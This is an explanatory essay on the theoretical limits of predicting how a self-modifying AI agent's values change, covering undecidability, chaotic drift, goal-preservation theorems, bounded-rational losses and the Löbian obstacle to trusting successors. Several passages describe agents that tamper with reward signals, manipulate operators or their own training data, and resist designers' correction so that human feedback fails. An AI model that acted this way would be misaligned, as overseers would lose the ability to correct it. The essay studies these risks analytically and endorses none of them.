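# Limits on predicting how a self-modifying learning agent's values will change

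## What counts as a forecast of an agent's values?

An artificial agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. Many agents keep changing after their makers build them. Training adjusts the numbers inside them, and some can edit the code, prompts and tools around those numbers. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe language-model agents that already propose changes to their own components, with an automatic check that accepts or rejects each proposal. Such changes can alter an agent's goals as well as its skill in pursuing them. People who rely on an agent would like to know what goals it will have later. Theorems from computer science and from the mathematics of change over time limit how far anyone can know this, but a theorem that rules out one sort of forecast may leave another possible, so it matters exactly what someone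 is trying to predict.

### An agent that changes step by step

Let sₜ stand for everything about the agent at step t that can affect what it does later, including its weights, its code and its stored memory. Let eₜ stand for the data or experience that reaches it at that step. A *modification operator* F turns one agent into the next:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, eₜ)

The *value trajectory* is the sequence of goals, or of dispositions that bear on goals, that the agent has along the way.

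Ordinary training fits this form. The state is θ, the weights, which are the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Each step measures the network's error L on a batch of examples Bₜ and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ; Bₜ), where ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase in error and η sets the size of the step. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats this as a map on the space of weights. The map is deterministic when every step uses all the data and random when the training program picks batches at random. Those random choices can be included in eₜ, and a single number, the *seed*, fixes all of them, so someone with the seed, the data and the starting weights could in principle replay the run.

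Self-editing has the same form, but the state has more parts. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, include five: the update rule, the family of functions the learner can represent, the architecture, the computing substrate, and the scheduler that picks and approves edits. Their example is a learner that uses a polynomial to sort numbers into two classes. It can switch to a different update rule, which changes how it searches, or raise the polynomial's degree by one, which changes what it can express. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) covers agents closer to current practice, in which a language model stays frozen while its prompts, tools and connecting code change. The current agent writes each edit, so each edit also changes the agent that writes the next one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability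 of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, allows the widest range of changes of the work cited here. He gives every program a number and lets the operator be any computable rule that maps one program's number to another's.

The boundary between an agent and its experience is partly a matter of convention. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a function from the agent's whole history to its next action. Under that definition, a standard reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards, never modifies its policy. Its habits change as its history grows, but the function stays the same. If we count the learned habits as part of sₜ, learning and self-editing are both changes to sₜ.

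A toy agent illustrates the definitions. It has two goals, the original one its makers gave it and a rival, and its whole state is one number w between 0 and 1, the weight it gives the original goal. Each batch of experience has a score e between 0 and 1 for how much it rewards the original goal, and after each batch the weight updates by the rule wₜ₊₁ = 0.9wₜ + 0.1eₜ. If w starts at 0.9 and every batch scores 0.4, w falls to 0.85, then to 0.805, and continues falling towards 0.4.

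### Utility functions, properties and dispositions

Formal models of rational agents equate values with a *utility function*, a formula that assigns a number to each possible history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose, together with each action, the utility function it will use at the next step. In one of their examples, a chess program that earns reward for winning finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent's values are explicit at every step, so anyone who can read the code can read them. The toy agent's utility is also explicit. It equals w times the agent's score on the original goal plus (1 − w) times its score on the rival goal.

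A trained network has no explicit formula for its values, and theorems about programs in general usually concern a *value property* instead, which is a yes-or-no condition on behaviour, such as "never takes an action of kind X". Gumbau Mezquita defines a value property as a set of input-output functions, and a program has the property when the function it computes belongs to the set. Two programs that produce the same output for every input therefore either both have the property or both lack it, even if their code differs.

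Describing an agent by properties of its behaviour instead of by a utility function loses information about its goal. Everitt and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives maximum utility whenever the latest action agrees with that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) go further in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions, and prove that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour under some planner. For example, an agent that competently seeks a reward R behaves just like one that seeks the opposite of R and gets every choice backwards. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the two explanations are about equally simple. Information is also lost in the toy agent's case. The property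 "sides with the original goal whenever the two goals conflict with equal stakes" holds exactly when w is at least one half, so it cannot distinguish 0.6 from 0.9, although an agent at 0.6 is far closer to switching sides.

A property covers every possible input, and nobody can observe a real system on all of them, so researchers measure *dispositions* instead. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, defines these as a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, quantify the idea. They ask a model 550 questions on 11 topics, sample five answers to each, and have a second model rate every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. A model's value on a topic is its average probability of each stance, and they repeat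 the measurement at intervals during training.

Estimating an agent's values from a sample of its choices introduces error. Suppose a tester offers the toy agent 200 choices between 1 − r units of the original goal and r units of the rival, with r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 each time. The agent chooses the original goal exactly when r is at most w, so the share of times it does so estimates w. At w = 0.6, the standard error is about 0.035.

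The results of real tests depend on how the questions are asked, which is a worse problem than sampling error. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 language models endorse in the abstract with the choices the same models make in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2 when every question forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "depends" or "equal preference". When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. The models were not retrained between tests, so an apparent change of values can come entirely from a change of test.

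Tests also sometimes miss a real change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. When up to three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

Test questions may also fail to resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list the usual reasons: the questions cover too few situations, testers often choose hard ones, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed suspect examples from a training set. The resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misbehaviour, but an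 audit of open-ended conversations showed little benefit. A forecast of a disposition is a forecast of a test result, and it takes a further argument to show that it is also evidence about a property, let alone a utility function.

### Five kinds of forecast

Someone who asks how an agent's values will change may want any of the following. Unless the table gives other values, w starts at 0.9 and every batch scores 0.4.

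| Kind of forecast | Question about the toy agent | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state at step t | What is w at step 10? | 0.574 |
| A property at step t | Is w at least one half at step 10? | Yes |
| Whether a property ever fails | Does w ever fall below one half? | Yes, first at step 16 |
| The probability of each outcome | If each batch scores 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, how likely is w to be below one half at step 6? | About 4.7% |
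| Confinement to a set | If every batch scores at least one half, can w ever leave the range from 0.5 to 1? | No |

Knowing an agent's exact state at a given step answers every question about its properties at that step. The period a forecast covers also matters a great deal. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) start from the standard assumption that a computer can simulate a physical system over any fixed period, given sufficiently precise starting conditions and, where chance plays a part, random bits. The hard questions are about periods with no end. Waiting long enough will reveal any failure of a property, but it can't show that the property holds forever, because the property could still fail at the next step.

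A confinement forecast predicts only that w will stay within a range, and it can be made before seeing the batches if their scores have a known lower bound. Suppose w is at least 0.5 and every future batch scores at least 0.5. The next w is then at least 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the same argument applies at every later step. The range from 0.5 to 1 is therefore an *invariant set*, one that the agent cannot leave once it is inside. The forecast doesn't specify where in the range w will be, but that may not matter for safety.

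Forecasts for real models are usually probabilities. The 4.7% in the table is the chance of six zero-scoring batches in a row (0.6⁶), the only way for w to fall that far in six steps. Chen and colleagues define their forecast as the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will meaningfully increase a given kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues forecast the rate at which each kind of misbehaviour will occur in conversations after release. Over an unlimited period, the corresponding forecast is the *long-run distribution*, the share of time a system spends in each region after it has settled. With random batches, the toy agent's w eventually hovers around 0.4, mostly below one half and sometimes above it.

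### What no computer can decide

The oldest limit on forecasts about programs dates from 1936, when Alan Turing described an idealised computer, the *Turing machine*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes it as having a finite number of internal states, an unlimited tape of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. A fixed table gives, for each state and symbol, the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. This simple machine can carry out any computation that any known computer can, given enough time and tape.

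The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Suppose a program H could do this correctly for every program and every input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when run on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and no such H exists. A class of questions is *undecidable* if no single algorithm always halts with the right answer. Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to almost any question about what a program does.

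The worst-case claim is that every proposed method fails on some member of the class. A particular member may still be predictable. The encyclopedia's example is a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries nobody knew whether it would halt, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and so showed that it never does. Engineers have also built tools that prove termination for a good deal of industrial code, including Windows device drivers. These tools can return "unknown", and Turing's proof does not rule out methods that may do so.

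A safety check on self-modification usually has to give an answer, because the change either goes ahead or it does not. Moser and colleagues therefore study a *gate*, a procedure that always halts and accepts or rejects a proposed modification. A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a bad modification and *complete* if it never rejects a good one. They count a modification as good if it truly improves the agent; for questions about values, a good modification is one that preserves the chosen value property. It is easy to build a gate with only one of these properties, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

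A gate for the toy agent could admit only batches scoring at least one half. This gate is sound because w cannot then fall below one half. It is also incomplete because, at w = 0.9, it would reject a batch scoring 0.4, which would only lower w to 0.85. The toy rule is so simple that a gate can be both sound and complete for the next step by computing 0.9w + 0.1e and comparing the result with one half.

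### Three obstacles and what would remove them

Nothing removes *undecidability* in the general case. Turing's argument holds however fast the computer or precise the measurements. Suppose the toy agent carries an arbitrary program Q and runs one instruction of it at each update, holding w at 0.9 while Q runs and setting it to 0 if Q halts. We can find the value of w at step 1,000 by running Q for 1,000 instructions, but whether w ever drops is the halting problem for Q, and no algorithm answers it for every agent of this kind. A designer can still build agents from a narrower class, or accept a gate that rejects some harmless changes.

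*Sensitivity to initial conditions* is the growth of small differences in the starting state into large ones later. Lyapunov exponents measure the rate of growth. If the toy rule instead doubles w and drops the whole-number part, 0.3 goes to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.2, and any error in the starting value doubles at each step. A tester who knows w to within 0.035, from the 200 choices above, loses track of it after about five steps. Asking 20,000 questions cuts the error tenfold but adds only about three steps to the *forecast horizon*, the number of steps ahead for which a forecast of a given precision holds. Perfect measurement would remove the problem, but each step added to the horizon takes many more questions. Other kinds of forecast can still work. Braverman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who may be unable to say whether it will rain on Wednesday but can still give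 a fairly accurate spread of temperatures for a date next year.

A question is *intractable* when a known procedure would answer it, but only with more computation or information than anyone can obtain. Suppose a developer can include or leave out each of 300 batches, and the effect of each batch depends on which others are included. Checking every selection would show whether any of them takes w below one half, but there are about 10⁹⁰ selections. A particular rule may allow a shortcut, as the original toy rule does, because the lowest-scoring batches lower w the most. A question can also be intractable because information is missing. If eₜ includes what users will type next year, no present calculation can supply it.

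Whether a question is undecidable or merely intractable depends on how wide a class of systems it covers. Every real computer has finite memory, and a deterministic machine with finitely many states and no outside input must either halt or return to an earlier state and loop, so exhaustive search can in principle determine which it will do. Gumbau Mezquita grants this for any one fixed finite system but adds that the search can be impractically long, as it would be for chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. The question becomes undecidable when a guarantee must hold for finite systems of every size. He argues that an agent free to rebuild itself needs this wider guarantee, because nobody knows beforehand which finite system it will become.

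## Will an agent that can rewrite its goals choose to keep them?

Some agents can influence how they change, and we can make one forecast about their goals without simulating their later states. An agent that judges every possible change by its present goals has a reason to reject changes to those goals, so it should keep its original goals.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that a capable agent will choose edits to its own software as it chooses any other action, by whether they serve its current goal. It would adopt a faster algorithm, which helps with everything it does afterwards, but reject a new goal, because its later versions would then work for something else. In his example, an arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, a change the agent would refuse if it foresaw the result. Omohundro also expects capable agents to work out explicitly what their goals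 are, because their later versions will edit themselves too and need to know what to preserve.

He allows three exceptions, which he considers odd. A utility function can refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing a different function in its place. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might make itself value revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show this to its opponents to deter them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds two cases of agents under pressure. A very poor agent might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military agent might prefer a partly changed goal to destruction.

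In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines how general the tendency to preserve goals is. He supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices decision theory then favours. He finds a bias towards preserving desires, but only in the weak sense that the agent is more likely to preserve them than chance would suggest. He also gives a case where protecting a goal prevents the agent from achieving it. An agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it changes the agent's goal to pressing the right one. To keep its original goal, the agent must never press the left button.

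### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues turn Omohundro's argument into theorems. In their model, each action also sets the agent's next utility function or policy. The agent picks the action with the highest expected sum of discounted utilities, Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ u(hₖ). Here t is the current step, k runs over this step and all later ones, hₖ is the history up to step k, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

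The model does not specify which utility function scores a later step, or which policy the agent expects to choose the action at that step. A *hedonistic* value function scores step k with uₖ₊₁, the utility function the agent will have by then. An *ignorant* value function scores every step with the current utility function, uₜ, and treats the current policy as choosing all later actions, even if the agent modifies itself. A *realistic* value function also uses uₜ throughout, but bases later actions on the policy the agent will actually have.

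Suppose the toy agent starts with w = 1, so that only the original goal counts, and that its training has ended. At each step it can work on the original goal and score 0.6 on it, or work on the easier rival goal and score 1 on that. It can also permanently set w to 0, starting from the next step. If γ is 0.9, a score of s at every step is worth s/(1 − 0.9), or 10s.

| Value function | Utility function that scores later steps | Policy expected to act | Value of keeping w at 1 | Value of setting w to 0 | Choice |
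|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 6 | 10 | Swap |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have then | 6 | 0.6 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal and scores nothing on the original one. Everitt and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment if the agent can choose a utility function that always returns 1, as the chess program did. That choice gives a total utility of 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible. They worry most about a version of this agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its easy utility, because people might find such an agent hard to stop.

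The ignorant agent expects to go on working for the original goal whether or not it swaps, so it rates the two choices equally. The theory can't predict more than this tie, because what the agent does next depends on how it breaks ties. If it tosses a coin at each step, its expected score on the original goal is about 1.1 instead of 6. The realistic agent foresees that it would work on the rival goal after the swap, so it values the swap at only 0.6, the score from the step it is about to take.

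### What the safety theorem proves

The theorem for realistic agents is that every later policy does as well as the original one, as measured by the original utility function u₁. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is still optimal by that measure. If it chose a successor that would act worse after some possible observation, the expected value of its choice would fall, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. Keeping the original policy would then have been better, which contradicts the assumption that the current policy is optimal.

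The agent can still make harmless edits, such as one that speeds up its calculations without changing its behaviour. The guarantee also covers only histories that the agent can reach, so a later policy may act badly on inputs that should never arise. A value property covers every input, so it can fail even when the theorem holds.

Each of the exceptions above breaks one of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that utility does not depend on the agent's modifications, which excludes utility functions that refer to themselves. It also assumes that observations do not depend on the modifications, so an opponent cannot notice that the agent now wants revenge and back off, and a marketer cannot pay the agent to change its goal. It ignores the resources that memory uses. Finally, it lets the agent combine any action with any modification or with none, whereas in Gallow's example pressing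 the left button forces a change of goal. The assumption about observations may be the most restrictive in practice, because an agent that bargains with people or other agents often gains by showing them that it has changed.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal does not neglect a goal it has, because by the time it acts differently it has a different one. This seems right for a toy agent that counts only the current step. Setting w to 0 and keeping it at 1 both earn 0.6 at that step, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. An agent whose present utility function also counts later steps would judge, before making the change, that it loses 5.4. The objection is a good one against the claim that all rational agents keep their goals, but Everitt and colleagues' theorem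 covers only agents with one particular kind of value function.

### Hibbard's propositions

An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. It covers policies that return both an action and the policy to use next, and shows that an optimal policy always returns itself as the next policy. The proof assumes a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program. It also assumes that the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better, on the grounds that it otherwise has no reason to change. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) restates the result and adds the requirement that the agent have enough computing power to calculate the values exactly.

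Hibbard's result depends heavily on the rule about strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues note that his proposition shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, and that it holds for ignorant agents too. Under Hibbard's rule, the ignorant toy agent would keep w at 1 because 6 is not more than 6. But if the swap also saved computing time worth 0.001, the ignorant agent would make it and lose 5.4 without noticing, while the realistic agent would still refuse. Everitt and colleagues drop the rule and prove that all optimal policies of a realistic agent are safe, however they break ties.

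### A fixed utility function with changing behaviour

An agent can keep its utility function and still come to act very differently. A realistic chess agent that values its reward signal will not rewrite its utility function to return 1, but the theorem does not rule out that it will tamper with the program that reports who won. Omohundro similarly warns that a chess robot whose utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins can simply increase that number. He proposes defining utility by what happens in the world instead.

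Hibbard tries to make that remedy precise by computing utility from the agent's learned model of its environment instead of from its raw observations. In one of his examples, the agent earns utility by matching a hidden variable that it must infer from its observations. Feeding itself false observations would make its guesses less accurate, so it chooses not to. The method requires the designer to describe what matters and the agent to find something in its model that fits the description. Hibbard accepts that the match may change as the model changes. If the description is "John Smith is healthy" and the agent matches it to a different John Smith after revising its model, the agent will look after that person instead, even though its utility function is the same.

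Designers may also want an agent to learn what to value. Hibbard discusses a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent holds a pool of candidate utility functions and weights each by its probability, given the agent's experience so far. The weighted sum is a single utility function that never changes, so the agent can learn a great deal about what to pursue without formally modifying its goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning instead replaces u₁ with a new function, a realistic agent will try to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because learning could replace its current goal. It will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in u₁. The forecast of stable goals is accurate in that case, but the stability is a problem because it helps preserve the mistake.

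### When small errors grow

Hibbard notes that his proof fails for agents that only approximately maximise utility, as any real agent must. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, work out how much damage imperfections can do. They use Everitt and colleagues' model and study four of them:

- An *ε-optimiser* chooses actions whose expected total utility is within ε of the best available.
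- An *ε-misaligned* agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at any step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent assigns probabilities that are wrong by up to ε for any event at the next step.
- An *impatient* agent discounts the future more steeply than it should, with γ in place of a correct factor γ*.

They measure the loss at step t as the value the agent could still obtain from that step on, minus the value it will obtain. The table gives their upper bounds on this loss, with values calculated for a correct discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The impatient agent uses a discount factor of 0.8. Utility at each step is at most 1, so an agent can lose at most 10.

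| Imperfection | Bound on the loss at step t | Step 1 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Impatience | about (2γ*ʰ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where h is the number of steps in which the agent's own weights halve | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

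Only the bound for suboptimal choices grows, and it grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at step 1 can accept any later loss up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹. For example, a realistic toy agent might accept any plan within 0.01 of the best. Working on the original goal forever is worth 6. At step 1 the agent could instead rewrite itself into a program that works on the original goal for 61 steps and then sets w to 0. That plan is worth 5.99, so the agent can accept it, but at step 62 it loses everything it could still have earned on the original goal.

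An ε-optimiser that cannot edit itself avoids this problem because it applies its tolerance afresh at every step. At step 61 it would find that abandoning the goal would lose 5.4, far more than the 0.01 it tolerates. A self-modifying agent can commit to a loss while the loss still looks small, and in doing so it replaces the procedure that would have caught the error later.

Agents with the other three imperfections optimise perfectly, but with slightly wrong information. Any harmful edit is a mistake by their own standards, so they refuse it, and being able to edit themselves causes no extra loss. Their losses are steady but can still be serious. In the table, an impatient agent may lose nearly half of the available value from the first step. These figures shouldn't be used to rank the four imperfections, because ε measures something different in each row and impatience has no ε.

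Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not predict that every imperfect optimiser will deteriorate. They show that some agents come within a constant factor of each bound. Their model gives people no way to correct the agent, and it limits the size of errors but does not specify how often large ones occur. The bound for suboptimal choices also grows more slowly for a more patient agent, reaching its ceiling at step 918 when γ = 0.99 and at step 67 when γ = 0.9. Setting ε to zero recovers Everitt and colleagues' theorem, but a small ε does not give a nearly perfect guarantee. Hibbard suggests that designers delay an agent's release until its estimated errors fall below a set threshold. An agent with a small error can pass such a test and still suffer a total loss later, if the error lies in how it chooses.

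### Agents that do not choose their updates

All these results concern changes that the agent chooses. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the agent regardless of what the current agent would prefer. A realistic toy agent with w = 0.9 would refuse to set w to 0, yet training batches that score 0.4 would still lower w. Since Everitt and colleagues do not count such learning as self-modification, their theorem can hold for an agent whose learned habits change completely. Similarly, Hibbard's optimal agent never chooses to alter its predictive model, but the model improves anyway because learning is part of the agent's definition.

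The theorems also assume a utility function, which a trained network may lack. Omohundro expects self-improving agents to acquire one because inconsistent preferences waste resources. He imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles. Dropping any one of these preferences would end the circle, but each choice leaves a different favourite city, and his argument does not determine which preference is dropped. For an agent that starts with inconsistent learned tendencies, his argument implies that its goals will become stable only after a period of change, but not what those goals will be.

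Even if a trained agent has something like a utility function, it is unclear which of the three value functions describes how it plans. Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic kind with reinforcement learning, where designers build agents to optimise reward at every step. Nobody writes the value function of a large network by hand, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that observing the network's behaviour would not show which of the three it uses without further assumptions.

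The forecast becomes more plausible again when a trained agent can influence its own training. Tětek and colleagues count several indirect routes as self-modification, including manipulating the human operator and exploiting software bugs. If the toy agent could pick its own batches, it could hold w at 0.9 indefinitely by choosing ones that score 0.9. To do this deliberately, an agent would have to foresee the effect of training, care about what happens afterwards and have some control over the data or the reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that such an agent would treat the people who set and enforce its goals as another part of its environment to shape. If it succeeded, its values would be easier to predict and harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises the concern that any self-modifying learner that hardens itself against future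 updates makes human feedback ineffective.

Language-model agents that edit their own prompts, tools and code fit the theory better than networks in training, because they choose their edits. But they are at best approximate optimisers, and Tětek and colleagues' bound grows in that case. Only measurement can show how far they drift in practice. Even an agent that chose perfectly would need to know what an edited version of itself would do. If it insisted on a proof, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, would limit how far it could trust the proofs of a successor as strong as itself.

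## Can an agent prove that its successors will keep its goals?

An agent that edits itself many times needs a very reliable way to check each edit. If each of 1,000 edits has an independent 0.1% chance of spoiling the goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving them all. A correct proof that an edit preserves the goal would eliminate that edit's risk. An agent could therefore approve a successor, whether an edited version of itself or a separate program, only after proving that the successor's actions will serve the agent's goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, and found that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle to this approach.

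*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as *tiling* when an agent that has them has no motive to change them. The term comes from the way a tile repeats across a floor. The paper makes this definition precise by splitting an agent into separate moments of decision. An earlier moment *trusts* a later one if it would not prefer to modify it, given the chance. The question of trust arises even for an agent that never builds a successor, because the agent will later make decisions that it cannot yet foresee.

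### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Let T be the formal theory in which the agent reasons. It consists of axioms and rules of inference, it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a computer can check any proof in it. T ⊢ P means that T proves the sentence P. Numbers can encode proofs, which are finite strings of symbols, so T can express facts about its own proofs. Let □P be the arithmetical sentence meaning "there is a proof of P in T", and let ⊥ be a falsehood such as 0 = 1. T is *consistent* if it does not prove ⊥.

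Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

if T ⊢ ¬□⊥, then T ⊢ ⊥.

In 1955 Martin Löb extended this from ⊥ to any sentence P:

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

The sentence □P → P expresses trust in T about P. It means that if T proves P, then P is true. Anyone who relies on T presumably believes this for every P. By Löb's theorem, however, T proves □P → P only when T also proves P.

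Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T ⊢ □P → P, and add ¬P to T. The enlarged theory proves that T has no proof of P, since otherwise P would be true. If T has no proof of P, adding ¬P to T cannot produce a contradiction, because deriving a contradiction from ¬P would prove P in T. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since ¬P contradicts T, T proves P.

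### Why the agent cannot approve a successor like itself

Let G be the statement that the agent's goal is achieved. The agent takes an action b only if T ⊢ b → G. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs.

1. The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove in T that the successor takes an action b only if □(b → G).
2. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that b → G is true for whichever b the successor takes.
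3. To get from □(b → G) to b → G, the agent needs T ⊢ □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T ⊢ b → G, in which case the agent could have approved b by itself.

For an action that would ruin the goal, the agent might instead try to prove that the successor will never take it. This would require a proof in T that T does not prove b → G. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof that T fails to prove some sentence also proves that T is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof within T. The agent therefore cannot approve the successor if the successor has even one harmful action available.

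The toy agent illustrates this odd result. Suppose it picks its own batches and admits one only if T proves that the next w will be at least 0.5. At w = 0.5, a batch scoring 0 would lower w to 0.45. If T is consistent, no successor that follows the rule will ever admit that batch, because T refutes "0.45 is at least 0.5". The agent can't prove that its successor is safe in this way, because it would have to prove that T contains no proof of that falsehood, and therefore that T is consistent.

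The obstacle arises because the successor's proofs can be of any length. If they were limited to a million symbols, an exhaustive search carried out in T could in principle check every string up to that length for a proof of a given sentence. The search would either find a proof, which would establish the sentence, or establish that none exists within the limit. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, traces the trouble to requiring a single proof of fixed length to guarantee all future proofs, however long. A limit would remove the difficulty, but the usual reason for building a successor is that it can reason further than its predecessor.

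### Successors that use weaker theories

One workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor's. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ together with the axioms □₀P → P, which mean that if T₀ proves P, then P is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. No theory in the series contains such axioms about itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't make any of them inconsistent. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₂, because the sentence it needs at step 3 is now □₂(b → G) → (b → G), which is an axiom of T₃.

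That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, and the chain stops there. Starting with a higher number only postpones the end. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ and replaces itself every day runs out of approvals in under three years. Pooling all the numbered theories into one helps a little. The pooled theory proves that each numbered theory is trustworthy, so an agent that uses it can give its successor any of them. But it has to choose one, and each later successor needs a lower-numbered theory. Each generation can therefore prove less than the one before, which is also a drawback for an agent that is trying to improve.

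### Trusting a successor without predicting it

An agent that could work out and check every action its successor will ever take would not have to rely on the successor's proofs, but it would already be as good at choosing actions as the successor and have little reason to build it. In *Vingean Reflection*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Soares (2015) study how an agent could reason reliably about more capable future versions of itself. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that authors cannot work out what a character much cleverer than themselves would do.

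An online article also called *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, since doing so would have required them to play as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that its moves would be directed at winning and would be effective. In a formal theory, the corresponding rule is that the agent may refer to its successor's actions only inside a quantifier. It may prove that every action the successor takes serves G, but it may not start from a list of those actions. Demski and colleagues call this requirement the *Vingean principle* and credit it to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

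The goal-preservation theorem of Everitt and colleagues does not show that an agent can trust a successor whose actions it cannot fully predict. Their realistic agent can work out what its successor would do in every situation, so it does not need to rely on trust.

### Proving that proofs will exist

Payor proposes a fix that uses only logic. It concerns a program that is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. Its designer wants the program, and every later program in every chain of successors, to accept the chocolate. A program is *good* if every program in every chain that starts with it accepts the chocolate.

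Let X be a program that accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor Y only if T proves that Y is good. X rejects an exact copy of itself because T can't prove that X is good. If it could, T would also prove that everything X accepts is good, and so would prove, for every Y, that if T proves Y is good, then Y is good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that a program that refuses the chocolate is good, which is false.

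Payor replaces "good" with a different condition, *certified*. A program is certified if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves to be certified. The definition refers to itself only inside a statement about what T proves, so it can be constructed by a standard method in logic. Let X′ be a program that accepts the chocolate and accepts Y only if T ⊢ "Y is certified". X′ is certified because its rule for accepting successors is the one the definition requires. T can prove this without assuming that any of its proofs are true, so X′ accepts a copy of itself, the copy accepts another copy, and the chain can continue forever. X′ also accepts every successor that X would have accepted.

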